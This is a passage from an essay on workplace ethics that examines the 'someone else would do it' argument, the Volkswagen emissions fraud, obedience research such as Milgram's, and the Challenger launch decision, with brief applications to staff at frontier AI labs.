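Here is an example with invented numbers, in which good is positive and harm is negative. George would do 10 units of harm in the laboratory and his rival would do 30. If George takes the post, the rival goes to a paint company and does 5 units of good. If George refuses, he eventually finds work testing drinking water and does 8 units of good. The effect of his taking the job is:

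−10 − (−30) + 5 − 8 = +17

On these figures he should accept, if nothing else matters. But suppose that the rival, having lost this post, finds one at another weapons laboratory and does 25 units of harm there. The effect is then:

−10 − (−30) − 25 − 8 = −13

Now George should refuse. Williams doesn't say where the rival goes, but a chemist keen on weapons research will probably look for it elsewhere. George should ask the older chemist about this before agreeing. Strictly, he would also have to ask whom the rival displaces at the second laboratory, and where that person goes.

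### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit whose president was MacAskill, had helped to popularise the argument. In 2015 it published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* and apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version. It still thought that people should compare what they would do in a job with what would happen without them. But this comparison shows only that their real impact is smaller than it looks. It may not be much smaller, and even if the harm they do is half what it seems, it can still be great.

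An employer often cannot fully replace someone who turns a job down. It may find nobody else at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse at the job. Suppose there is a chance, q, that George's rival would have turned the job down and the laboratory would have left it empty. In that case, George does 10 units of harm by joining and forgoes the 8 units of good he would have done elsewhere, while the rival does the same thing either way, so the effect is −18. If the rival would have accepted, the effect is 17 on the first set of figures. The expected effect is therefore 17 × (1 − q) − 18 × q, or 17 − 35q. This is negative if q is more than about 0.49, so on these figures George should refuse unless his rival is at least slightly more likely than not to take the job.

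80,000 Hours thought people had misused the argument in both directions. Some dismissed the harm they would do in a bad job. Others assumed they would add little at a good organisation because somebody equally able would take their place, and the advisers feared this had put people off working at 80,000 Hours itself. The advisers still used the argument in favour of large donations, which other people are unlikely to make, but no longer thought it justified taking harmful jobs. On most views that do not judge acts only by their consequences, you may not shoot somebody even if a hit man is about to do so.

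In June 2017 80,000 Hours published longer advice, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, with MacAskill as a co-author. By default, it advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even for someone who expects to do more good overall and thinks someone else would take the job if she didn't. The work might violate people's rights. It might also damage her character and reputation, or make it more acceptable for others to take such jobs without donating anything. She is probably too optimistic about the benefits, especially if she stands to gain money or status. Even if she is convinced only consequences matter, she should allow for the possibility that she is wrong. There is often a similar job that does less harm.

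The advice allows exceptions for cases like Schindler's. 80,000 Hours suggests that serious harm may be permissible if the benefits are about 100 times as large, though the figure could range from 10 to 1,000 depending on how much weight one gives to consequences. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. These figures are rough impressions of what philosophers think, and using them requires knowing how large the harms and benefits are, which we seldom do.

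In the invented example, George does 10 units of harm to prevent 30, so the benefit is only three times the harm. It is not very convincing for him to call the harm a side effect of keeping his rival out, because he keeps his rival out by doing the research, and the purpose of the research is to make better weapons. In 2013 MacAskill counted the arms industry as merely controversial, but the later advice includes weapons development in a tentative list of jobs that are probably too harmful even for someone who donates her pay.

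### If every chemist accepts

Suppose a hundred chemists could do the laboratory's work, and some are keener on it than others. All except the keenest can say that someone worse would take the job if they refused. But people who say "someone else would do it" often mean only that the replacement would be just as bad, and all hundred may be able to say that. If that excuses each of them, the laboratory can hire everyone it needs and nobody is responsible for the weapons, even though the laboratory would have made none if all hundred had refused. Thompson rejected the excuse for much the same reason.

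Chief executives can also argue that someone else would do the same job. Venkatesh's doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, discusses Chuck Prince, who ran Citigroup before the financial crisis of 2007–8. From 2005 he authorised a rapid expansion of its business in securities backed by risky mortgages. If he had held back, Citigroup would have kept losing business to its rivals or replaced him with someone more willing.

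Venkatesh, a utilitarian, thinks George should take the job. But he thinks that groups should also do whatever leads to the most well-being, so scientists as a group should refuse such work. George then cannot both do what he should do and play his part in what his profession should do, which would explain why people in his position feel torn. Venkatesh argues that scientists can make decisions as a group because, unlike motorists who happen to be on the same road, they have enough in common and enough contact with one another to organise.

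A profession can't control each of its members, but it can establish a norm against certain work. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which people did not use "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify a selfish act when a social norm already marked the act as immoral. Without such a norm, the prospect of a replacement made them more inclined to act selfishly. The number of chemists willing to take George's place may therefore depend partly on how many others have openly refused. Williams thought George too obscure to set a precedent, and he may have been right about one chemist, but people would be more likely to notice if a hundred refused.

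Williams saw another danger in acting on what a worse person would do. A utilitarian will always take the least bad step that prevents something worse. An opponent who knows this can keep escalating, and the utilitarian has to respond each time, until both reach disaster, though no single step was unreasonable. Williams concluded that people need a firm disposition to hold back, even when this has very bad results in the particular case. AI companies face the same danger if they accept the race argument, the claim that a lab should build dangerous AI because less careful rivals will build it anyway. Each lab that acts on this claim gives the others more reason to do the same.

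### Justification and blame

Whether someone else would do the job matters to George's decision because it affects what happens if he refuses, but how much it matters depends on the job. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi describes a biochemist, Gina, who may turn down the more useful of two jobs, partly because several of her classmates could do it equally well. Yet he counts developing ever more lethal germ weapons among the jobs that are wrong in themselves, so he would presumably not let George justify taking such a job on the grounds that someone else would. These views are consistent because nobody needs Gina in particular to do good work that others will do anyway, while each chemist has a separate duty not to make such weapons. It seems too strict to say that this duty could never give way, but George would need good evidence that taking the job would make a large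 difference.

Whether someone else would have taken the job matters less to blame. Suppose two chemists take identical weapons jobs for the money, each believing that nobody else would have accepted. One is right, but an equally able chemist would have taken the other's job. The two seem equally to blame, since they did the same work with the same beliefs and were equally free to refuse, so having a replacement does not excuse the second. In practice, people may judge otherwise. *If not me, then who* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes a model of how people assign responsibility, which predicts that they hold a person more responsible the harder she would have been to replace. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much depended on her, which is different from how badly she behaved.

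The rival helps George's case, if at all, only as part of a justification, and only if George took the job because of him. Gardner required the same of the man who lent tools to a burglar. The philosopher Felix Pinkert, whose view Venkatesh discusses, would also require George to be someone who would have refused the job if no worse candidate had been waiting.

Even if George had a good justification, he would have helped to make the weapons, so under Kutz's Complicity Principle he would be accountable for the harm they caused and would owe their victims an explanation. Venkatesh goes further. He thinks blame discourages others from doing such work, so other scientists could be right to blame George, and George could be right to feel guilty, even though he ought to have taken the job. This seems unfair if George did what he should have done. His colleagues could demand his reasons without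 condemning him in advance, and they could keep asking, because his reasons may not last. If the rival loses interest in weapons a year later and George stays for the salary, he has lost his justification, although his work is the same.

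## The Volkswagen emissions fraud: engineers told to break the law

Unlike George, who could turn down the weapons laboratory before he owed it anything, James Liang had worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department for more than twenty years when his managers assigned him to make illegal software work. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and went to prison. His lawyer told the court that Liang had followed orders.

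### How the software cheated

US regulators measure a new car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car drive in place. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds that the regulators publish in advance. In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had designed software to recognise these patterns, which is legally called a defeat device. During a test, the car kept its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, within the legal limit. On the road, it ran its emissions controls much less effectively and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

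Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars in America, where stricter emissions limits were due to take full effect in 2007. By 2006 the managers responsible for the new engine had realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that it was pure "cycle-beating" and absolutely could not go into the American cars. That autumn some lower-ranking engineers objected, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November this manager heard an explanation of the software, decided to go ahead with it, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

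In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, using a document that showed how the software worked, and each manager told them to destroy it. The engineers then found that the software could tell a test from a drive more precisely by using the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Some employees were worried about this and asked their superiors to decide. Their superiors approved the function in April 2013, and Volkswagen later added it to cars already on the road, telling the owners that the update was an improvement.

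The fraud was exposed after researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road and found that the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year. In August 2015 managers approved a script for a meeting with Californian officials that would have concealed the fraud. An employee at the meeting disobeyed and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road than in tests. By then the Volkswagen group had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States.

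### Liang's plea and sentence

*Text of the plea agreement entered into by Volkswagen engineer James Robert* (2016), republished by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor, describes Liang's part in the fraud. He helped calibrate the software and make it work. In March 2007 he sat in meetings where his colleagues described the engine to regulators in detail but left out the device, and he knew they were deceiving the regulators. He moved to the United States in 2008 to help launch the cars, with the title Leader of Diesel Competence. When the regulators began asking questions in 2014, he discussed with colleagues how to answer without revealing the device.

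Liang's lawyer, Daniel Nixon, gave the court two explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017) reports Nixon as saying that Liang had followed orders to keep his job and support his family. The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017) quotes him as saying that Liang "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer". These explanations differ because removing the threat to his job would stop an engineer who acts from fear but not one who acts from loyalty.

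Prosecutors conceded that Liang had not been the mastermind. But they argued, in a memo quoted in the BBC's *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*, that unless courts also punished individuals, future employees might justify crimes as "doing their jobs" or "following orders". Taking into account his help with the investigation, they asked for a $20,000 fine and three years in prison, out of a maximum of five.

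Judge Sean Cox sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Taylor (2017), in *Volkswagen Dieselgate engineer jailed*, reports how Cox answered the defence. Cox called Liang "too loyal" to the company, treating his loyalty as part of what had gone wrong. He also pointed out that Volkswagen paid the rent on Liang's five-bedroom house in an exclusive Californian suburb, and said Liang had not wanted to walk away from that life and income, "which would have been the right thing to do".

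Liang was one of the lowest-ranking people charged at that point, according to *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* (Amwal Al Ghad, reprinting Reuters). Oliver Schmidt, an executive who had overseen emissions issues in the United States, later got seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine (Davies 2017, *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence in the Diesel Emissions Cheating*). The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion in Criminal*).

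### The German verdicts of 2025

In May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, got four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, formerly a top engineer, got two years and seven months. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) links Hadler's conviction to the sale of more than 2 million cars and Jelden's to nearly 3 million. The other two managers received suspended sentences. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that a former department head got one year and ten months, and that the highest-ranking of the four, who had been on the Volkswagen brand's development board, got one year and three months. The verdicts were still open to appeal.

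The court put the damage at about €2.1 billion but did not consider the four equally responsible. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the court held each of them guilty of fraud from the time he knew about the software. This is close to the knowledge condition that philosophers attach to blame, and it explains how a senior manager can be less guilty than a junior one. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that many people had developed the engines, dividing the labour in a very hierarchical system, and that prosecutors had not charged everyone who played a key role.

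The defendants considered themselves scapegoats, and the industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer used the same word in Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, has always denied responsibility, and in July 2025 the court provisionally halted his trial because he was too ill, as dpa-AFX reported in *Dieselprozess gegen Winterkorn vorerst gestoppt* (2025). It may well be unfair that some people go to prison while others who did as much or more never stand trial, but that is a complaint about how the state distributes punishment. Hadler would be no less responsible if his superiors were guilty too, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

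### Superior orders in law

The best-known legal rules on obedience come from war crimes trials. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up seven principles from the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, which had tried leading Nazis. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on the order of a government or a superior is still responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". A soldier who would have been shot on the spot for refusing, for example, may have had no real choice. The Commission didn't say how much pressure removes that choice.

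The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order relieves a person of criminal responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article covers orders from civilian superiors as well as military ones.

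Neither rule governs emissions fraud, but if they did, Liang would have failed all three conditions in Article 33. An employment contract creates no legal duty to commit a crime, he admitted that he knew Volkswagen was cheating, and a device whose whole purpose is to deceive a regulator is plainly unlawful. Principle IV would not have excused him either, because he could have resigned. The Article 33 conditions do help some of his colleagues. A technician who installed the 2014 update in a garage, believing it was an ordinary improvement, would have a good excuse, because the managers had deceived her too.

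### Whether an order can create a duty

So far, orders have appeared only as an excuse. But soldiers and officials sometimes go further and claim that they had a duty to obey, so what they did was not wrong at all. The political philosopher David Estlund defends a version of this claim in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). He compares the soldier to a jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent. If the prisoner had a fair trial, the jailer should normally keep him locked up. Trials sometimes convict innocent people, but it would be worse if each jailer released anyone he believed innocent, and doing so would put one man's opinion above a procedure that everyone has reason to accept. Likewise, suppose a democracy decides to go to war through a fair process that carefully considers whether the war is just. If it makes an honest mistake, its soldiers may still be obliged to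 fight, even though it would be wrong for them to fight the same war on their own initiative.

Estlund holds that a mistaken order is binding only if the mistake is honest and the process is reasonably good at judging the question, and that some orders, such as one to massacre prisoners, are too wicked for any vote to make binding. Many philosophers still reject his conclusion. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause act wrongly even when their government has ordered them to. The people they kill are mostly foreigners who had no vote, whereas a convict at least had his side heard in court. This objection seems strong, but Estlund needs only one kind of case in which an order creates a duty, and the jailer is a fairly convincing one.

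A company has much less claim to obedience. Its managers answer to its owners and normally meet to decide what will sell, and they have no procedure for fairly weighing what they owe to outsiders. Volkswagen is more democratic than most companies. German law gives employees half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the shareholders' votes. But according to the plea agreement, the people who approved the device were senior employees below the management board. Even a unanimous vote of both boards would have left out the Americans who had to breathe the exhaust. Those Americans had a say in the Clean Air Act through their elected representatives. If a fair democratic process has the authority that Estlund describes, Liang should have deferred to Congress.

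Managers can still create duties for their staff. An engineer who thinks the company should build electric cars may be obliged to work hard on a diesel one, because she agreed to take direction and the choice is up to her managers. But she can't promise her employer something she had no right to do. A promise to help a friend rob a shop creates no duty to turn up, and an employment contract works the same way.

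No company could function if staff obeyed only the orders they agreed with, which is a good reason to carry out orders that seem unwise. But companies can function without fraud, so this doesn't justify obeying an order to defraud the public. Orders that are legal but may be very harmful are more difficult. When the leaders of a frontier lab decide to train a model that an employee considers dangerous, often no legislature has examined or approved that decision. Their order can then settle which of several permissible tasks she should do, but it doesn't make training the model right if doing so would be wrong.

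Some people instead attribute what they did to their role rather than to themselves. Arthur Applbaum, who writes on professional ethics, examined this defence in *Professional Detachment* (1995) through Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson served the king, then beheaded him for the revolutionaries, and later beheaded many of them too. Applbaum imagines Sanson arguing that he killed nobody as a man, because the Executioner of Paris carried out the lawful sentences and he merely held that office.

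Some acts are possible only because of roles. Nobody can score a goal without the rules of football, or execute a convict without a court. But the footballer has also kicked a ball, and the executioner has also cut off a man's head. The role adds a second description of the act without removing the first. Likewise, Liang was a Leader of Diesel Competence, but he also tuned software that he knew would deceive people. Sanson's appeal to his office excuses too much, since it works equally well for every regime. He would do better to argue, like Estlund's jailer, that the courts he served were fair, but that defence would hardly cover the Terror, when the revolutionary tribunal sent people to the guillotine after trials lasting minutes.

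### Experiments on obedience

Psychologists have long studied why ordinary people like Liang do as they are told. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter at Yale told 40 men that they were taking part in research on memory. He told each to give a man strapped to a chair in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man in the chair was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65 per cent) went to 450. Many sweated, trembled and protested as they continued.

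Milgram reported many variations of his experiment in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end. When two supposed fellow participants refused to go on, 4 of 40 went to the end. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant did only a supporting task, 37 of 40 did. Most people in a large organisation are in something like this last position.

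Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). In the version he used, the man in the next room first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Four-fifths of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the highest voltage, so Burger could stop there and spare people the worst of the stress. Of his 40 participants, 28 (70 per cent) were ready to go past 150 volts, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This shows that people still begin to obey, but not how many would continue to the end.

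Some participants may have seen through the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Gina Perry and colleagues, 2020) analysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that participants who believed the man was in pain were more likely to stop. The 65 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and stop feeling responsible. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people carry on because they identify with the experimenter and believe in the scientific purpose he represents. They point to the last of the experimenter's four replies, the only one that is a bare command. In Burger's study, nobody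 who heard it continued, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted three times. In a later online experiment, *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014), Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney gave each group a different prompt to continue an unpleasant task, and appeals to the value of the research kept people going longer than orders did.

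In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied how it feels to obey orders. Pairs of women took turns pressing one of two keys, one of which took a little money from the partner or gave her a painful shock. Sometimes the woman chose the key, and sometimes an experimenter standing beside her told her which to press. A tone followed each press, and she estimated the delay between the two. People usually judge this delay to be shorter after a movement they chose than after one somebody forced on them. The women gave longer estimates under orders, as if the result were less their own doing, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Psychologists dispute how well such estimates measure a sense of agency, but the women also said they felt less responsible under orders.

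Nixon's phrase about blindly carrying out a crime from misguided loyalty combines Milgram's explanation with Haslam and Reicher's. Haslam and Reicher's fits Volkswagen better, because people who act as mere instruments don't usually improve the plan, and the engineers worked out how to use the steering wheel to detect emissions tests. But the engineers also resembled Milgram's participants. More than once they took an objection to a superior, accepted the answer and went back to work. The device also grew in steps, each a small addition to what they had already done.

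### How far pressure excuses

Blame requires that a person could have acted otherwise. Milgram's experiments don't show that most people can't, because a third of his participants stopped under the same pressure, and far more stopped when somebody else refused first. So even if two-thirds of people would do the same, that doesn't mean they are compelled to, and it isn't enough to excuse them.

Caspar's result does not excuse the women either. They felt less responsible for what happened, but they understood the order and pressed the key themselves. If feeling less responsible made people less responsible, an organisation could reduce its staff's guilt just by giving more orders. The experiments do give us reason to be modest when we judge, since someone who fails where most people fail has not shown unusual malice. People who know about the experiments can also prepare, for example by deciding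 what they will refuse and finding a colleague who will refuse with them.

The harm a person would suffer by refusing an order can excuse obeying it. The clearest case is a threat to life. In 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of unarmed men after the fall of Srebrenica. He said that when he refused, his commander told him to line up with the victims. In 1997 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled, by three votes to two, that even a threat to life was not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. Erdemović eventually got five years. The Rome Statute allows a defence of duress to someone who faces death or serious injury, but only if he acts reasonably and does not intend a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

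Losing a job is much less serious than being shot, though it can still be a disaster for someone with children, debts and no other prospects. The threat of it might excuse a clerk who backdates a letter on her manager's instructions, but it is a much weaker excuse for a large wrong, and it weakens further with time. If Liang would have lost his job in 2006 for refusing to work on the device, that might lessen the blame for his first months on it, while he looked for another post. But he stayed with the fraud for nine years, and an experienced diesel engineer could surely have found other work in that time.

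Discomfort alone is the weakest excuse for obeying an order to do wrong. Milgram told his participants that they would keep the money whatever happened, so those who refused lost only the experimenter's approval. The experiments are therefore good evidence that embarrassment and goodwill are enough to make people obey. An engineer at a frontier lab who goes along with something wrong because she admires her manager is in much the same position. If her right to stay in the country depends on her job, she has a better excuse, at least until she has had time to find another employer. She might also say that she went along because her manager understood the matter better. Liang could not say this, because he knew exactly what the software was for.

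## The Challenger launch: engineers whose managers overruled them

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The engineers had more reason than Liang to wonder whether their managers knew better. Nobody had ordered them to do anything illegal, and the managers had looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, which is part of a manager's job.

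### The seals and the cold

The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned* compares the boosters to stacked tin cans. At each joint, two synthetic rubber rings, called O-rings, kept the burning gas in. Sometimes gas got past the inner ring, and engineers called this blow-by. If both rings failed, the shuttle could be lost.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, examined the boosters afterwards. He writes in *Pre-Disaster Background* that gas had blown past the inner seals of two joints and blackened the grease behind them. In a memo that July, he warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol had a team working on the problem, but the shuttles kept flying.

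On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted 18°F (−8°C) overnight at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon preparing charts, and that evening they joined a conference call with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which oversaw the boosters. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the call from testimony.

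Boisjoly argued that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The joint flexed at ignition, and he thought the outer ring would probably hold if the inner one failed within about the first 170 milliseconds. After that, he had much less confidence in it. A cold inner ring might seal too slowly and fail when the outer ring could no longer back it up.

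Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the risk, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that there had also been blow-by on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that there had been much more on the cold flight. Lund then recommended not launching with the seals below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected this reasoning. He objected that NASA had flown 24 times without such a limit, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, and that the limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

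During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that an inner ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the outer ring would seal if the inner one failed.

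When Thiokol rejoined the call and announced its new recommendation, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, went on arguing with the NASA managers beside him. He told them he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the decision to a board of inquiry.

After the accident, McDonald alerted the Commission to the call, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly gave it his memo. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reports that colleagues shunned Boisjoly and that he had to leave the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

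### Vaughan's account of a normal decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed something similar and planned to use the launch as an example of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she changed her mind after reading NASA's documents. The Commission had been angry to learn that Mulloy waived a formal constraint on launches six times in a row. But Mulloy had followed NASA's rules, under which a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and approved an exception.

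Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeatedly went through the same steps. Engineers found damage to a seal, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, it became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers made these decisions together, and until the night of the call even Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

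She also doubts that the engineers were united. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. Both could be right, because engineers who favoured the launch had no need to argue for it once the managers were doing so. The managers may have seen two men protesting and several others saying nothing.

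When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to the argument. "You make us sound like puppets," he said. His objection is good if her account is meant to show that nobody could have acted differently. Boisjoly and Thompson worked in the same culture as everyone else and still saw that this launch was different. Vaughan shows that the managers probably didn't think they were gambling with people's lives, which makes them less blameworthy than Volkswagen's managers. They could still have been negligent, because people can follow every rule and miss something they should have noticed.

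### Raz's test of authority

A leader's order can give someone a reason to act even if she still thinks it mistaken, and his judgement can give her a reason to think that she is the one who is mistaken. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that helps decide both when to follow an order and when to defer to a judgement. On his test, you should normally accept someone's authority if you are more likely to act on the reasons you already have by following his directives than by deciding for yourself. For example, a patient has reason to take the dose that will cure her, and she is more likely to take it if she listens to her doctor than if she guesses.

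Raz thought that a directive that passes this test should replace your own weighing of the reasons. If two people take a quarrel to an arbitrator and then reopen it because they dislike the ruling, they might as well not have gone. You may still reject an obvious mistake, because you can spot one without redoing all the work. If you add up whole numbers and get a fraction, you know the sum is wrong even if it is only off by a half, whereas you might miss an error of thousands unless you checked every line.

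Whether someone should defer to an authority also depends on the person and the subject. Most people should trust the government on whether a drug is safe, but an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to. Likewise, an engineer might defer to her manager about the budget but not about how rubber seals behave in the cold.

To apply the test, an employee has to ask whether her leader is more likely than she is to get this question right. That depends on whether he knows more about it, whether he has a stake in the answer, and whether he has heard the objections. Knowing more helps little if he wants a particular answer, and even an honest expert can be wrong if nobody tells him what the staff have found.

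It can be better to follow an engineer's judgement than her manager's even if he is right more often. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed launches are dangerous. The engineer correctly judges 80 per cent of both the safe and the dangerous launches. Her manager, who is keen to fly, approves all 90 safe launches but stops only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. He is right 92 times out of 100 and she is right 80 times. But he lets 8 dangerous launches go ahead, while she lets through 2 and delays 18 safe ones. If a dangerous launch is more than three times as bad as a needless delay, it is better to follow her.

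The manager's approval is also weak evidence of safety. He approves 98 launches, of which 8 are dangerous, so his approval lowers the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to about 8. If he says no, however, everyone should listen, because he never stops a safe launch.

### Who had reason to defer to whom

Thiokol's managers had a reasonable case. They understood engineering, and Mason knew of tests in which a ring sealed even with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F (−1°C) in which a ring had worked, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Boisjoly could not quantify his worry. He had seen the burnt joints himself, but he had only two flights to compare, and the warm one also had blow-by.

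There was better evidence in the records of earlier flights. Seals had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300

This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known. Still, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte thinks a chart of all the flights might well have changed the decision. Judging by what was said that night, neither side clearly knew more about the seals. The engineers knew at least as much as the managers, so they had no reason to give up their own view.

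The managers also had an interest in approving the launch, because NASA was a major customer and plainly wanted to go ahead. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he couldn't. He said he should have noticed the switch. Such proof was hardly possible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five joints had held even on the day of the disaster. When neither side can prove its case, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, and with seven lives at stake it should have fallen on those who wanted to launch.

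Marshall had good reason to defer to Thiokol, which had built the boosters, and Hardy said he would. But Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Thiokol therefore changed its advice partly because Marshall disagreed, and Marshall then relied on the new advice as the contractor's expert opinion. It was reasonable for each to take the other seriously, but Thiokol's agreement was not independent support for Marshall's view, because that view had helped produce it.

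The officials with the final say never heard the objections. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the seals, an issue he considered settled at his own level. Aldrich, Aldrich's superior and the launch director all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had. Vaughan found that information was regularly lost as it moved up the hierarchy. Engineers might argue about a risk for a whole day at the lowest level of review, but at the top level their arguments were reduced to two pages and ten minutes.

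Objections can also fail because they are too polite. On the morning of the launch, a manager at Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA that his company could not assure that it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's head of shuttle work thought this meant "don't launch". NASA's Arnold Aldrich took it to mean a small extra risk, and the Commission found the advice ambiguous.

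Boisjoly never accepted the managers' judgement, but he told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer out and then decide. That view is right for most management decisions, since somebody has to settle the schedule and the budget. It is less convincing for a risk to seven astronauts who knew nothing of the argument. When NASA asked if anyone disagreed, he could have said that he still did. His silence is understandable after hours of arguing, and NASA had already heard his reasons. But the people in Florida and Alabama did not know that he and Thompson had kept objecting during the break.

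Staff at a frontier lab can ask the same questions of their leaders. A chief executive may know more than they do about rivals' plans and the company's finances, but the people who test a model usually know more about how it behaves. He may also gain from an early release. Before deciding whether to defer to him, a tester could find out whether he has read her results or only a summary, and what result would have made him delay. If he can't name one, his approval is not much evidence that the model is safe.

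### What engineering codes require

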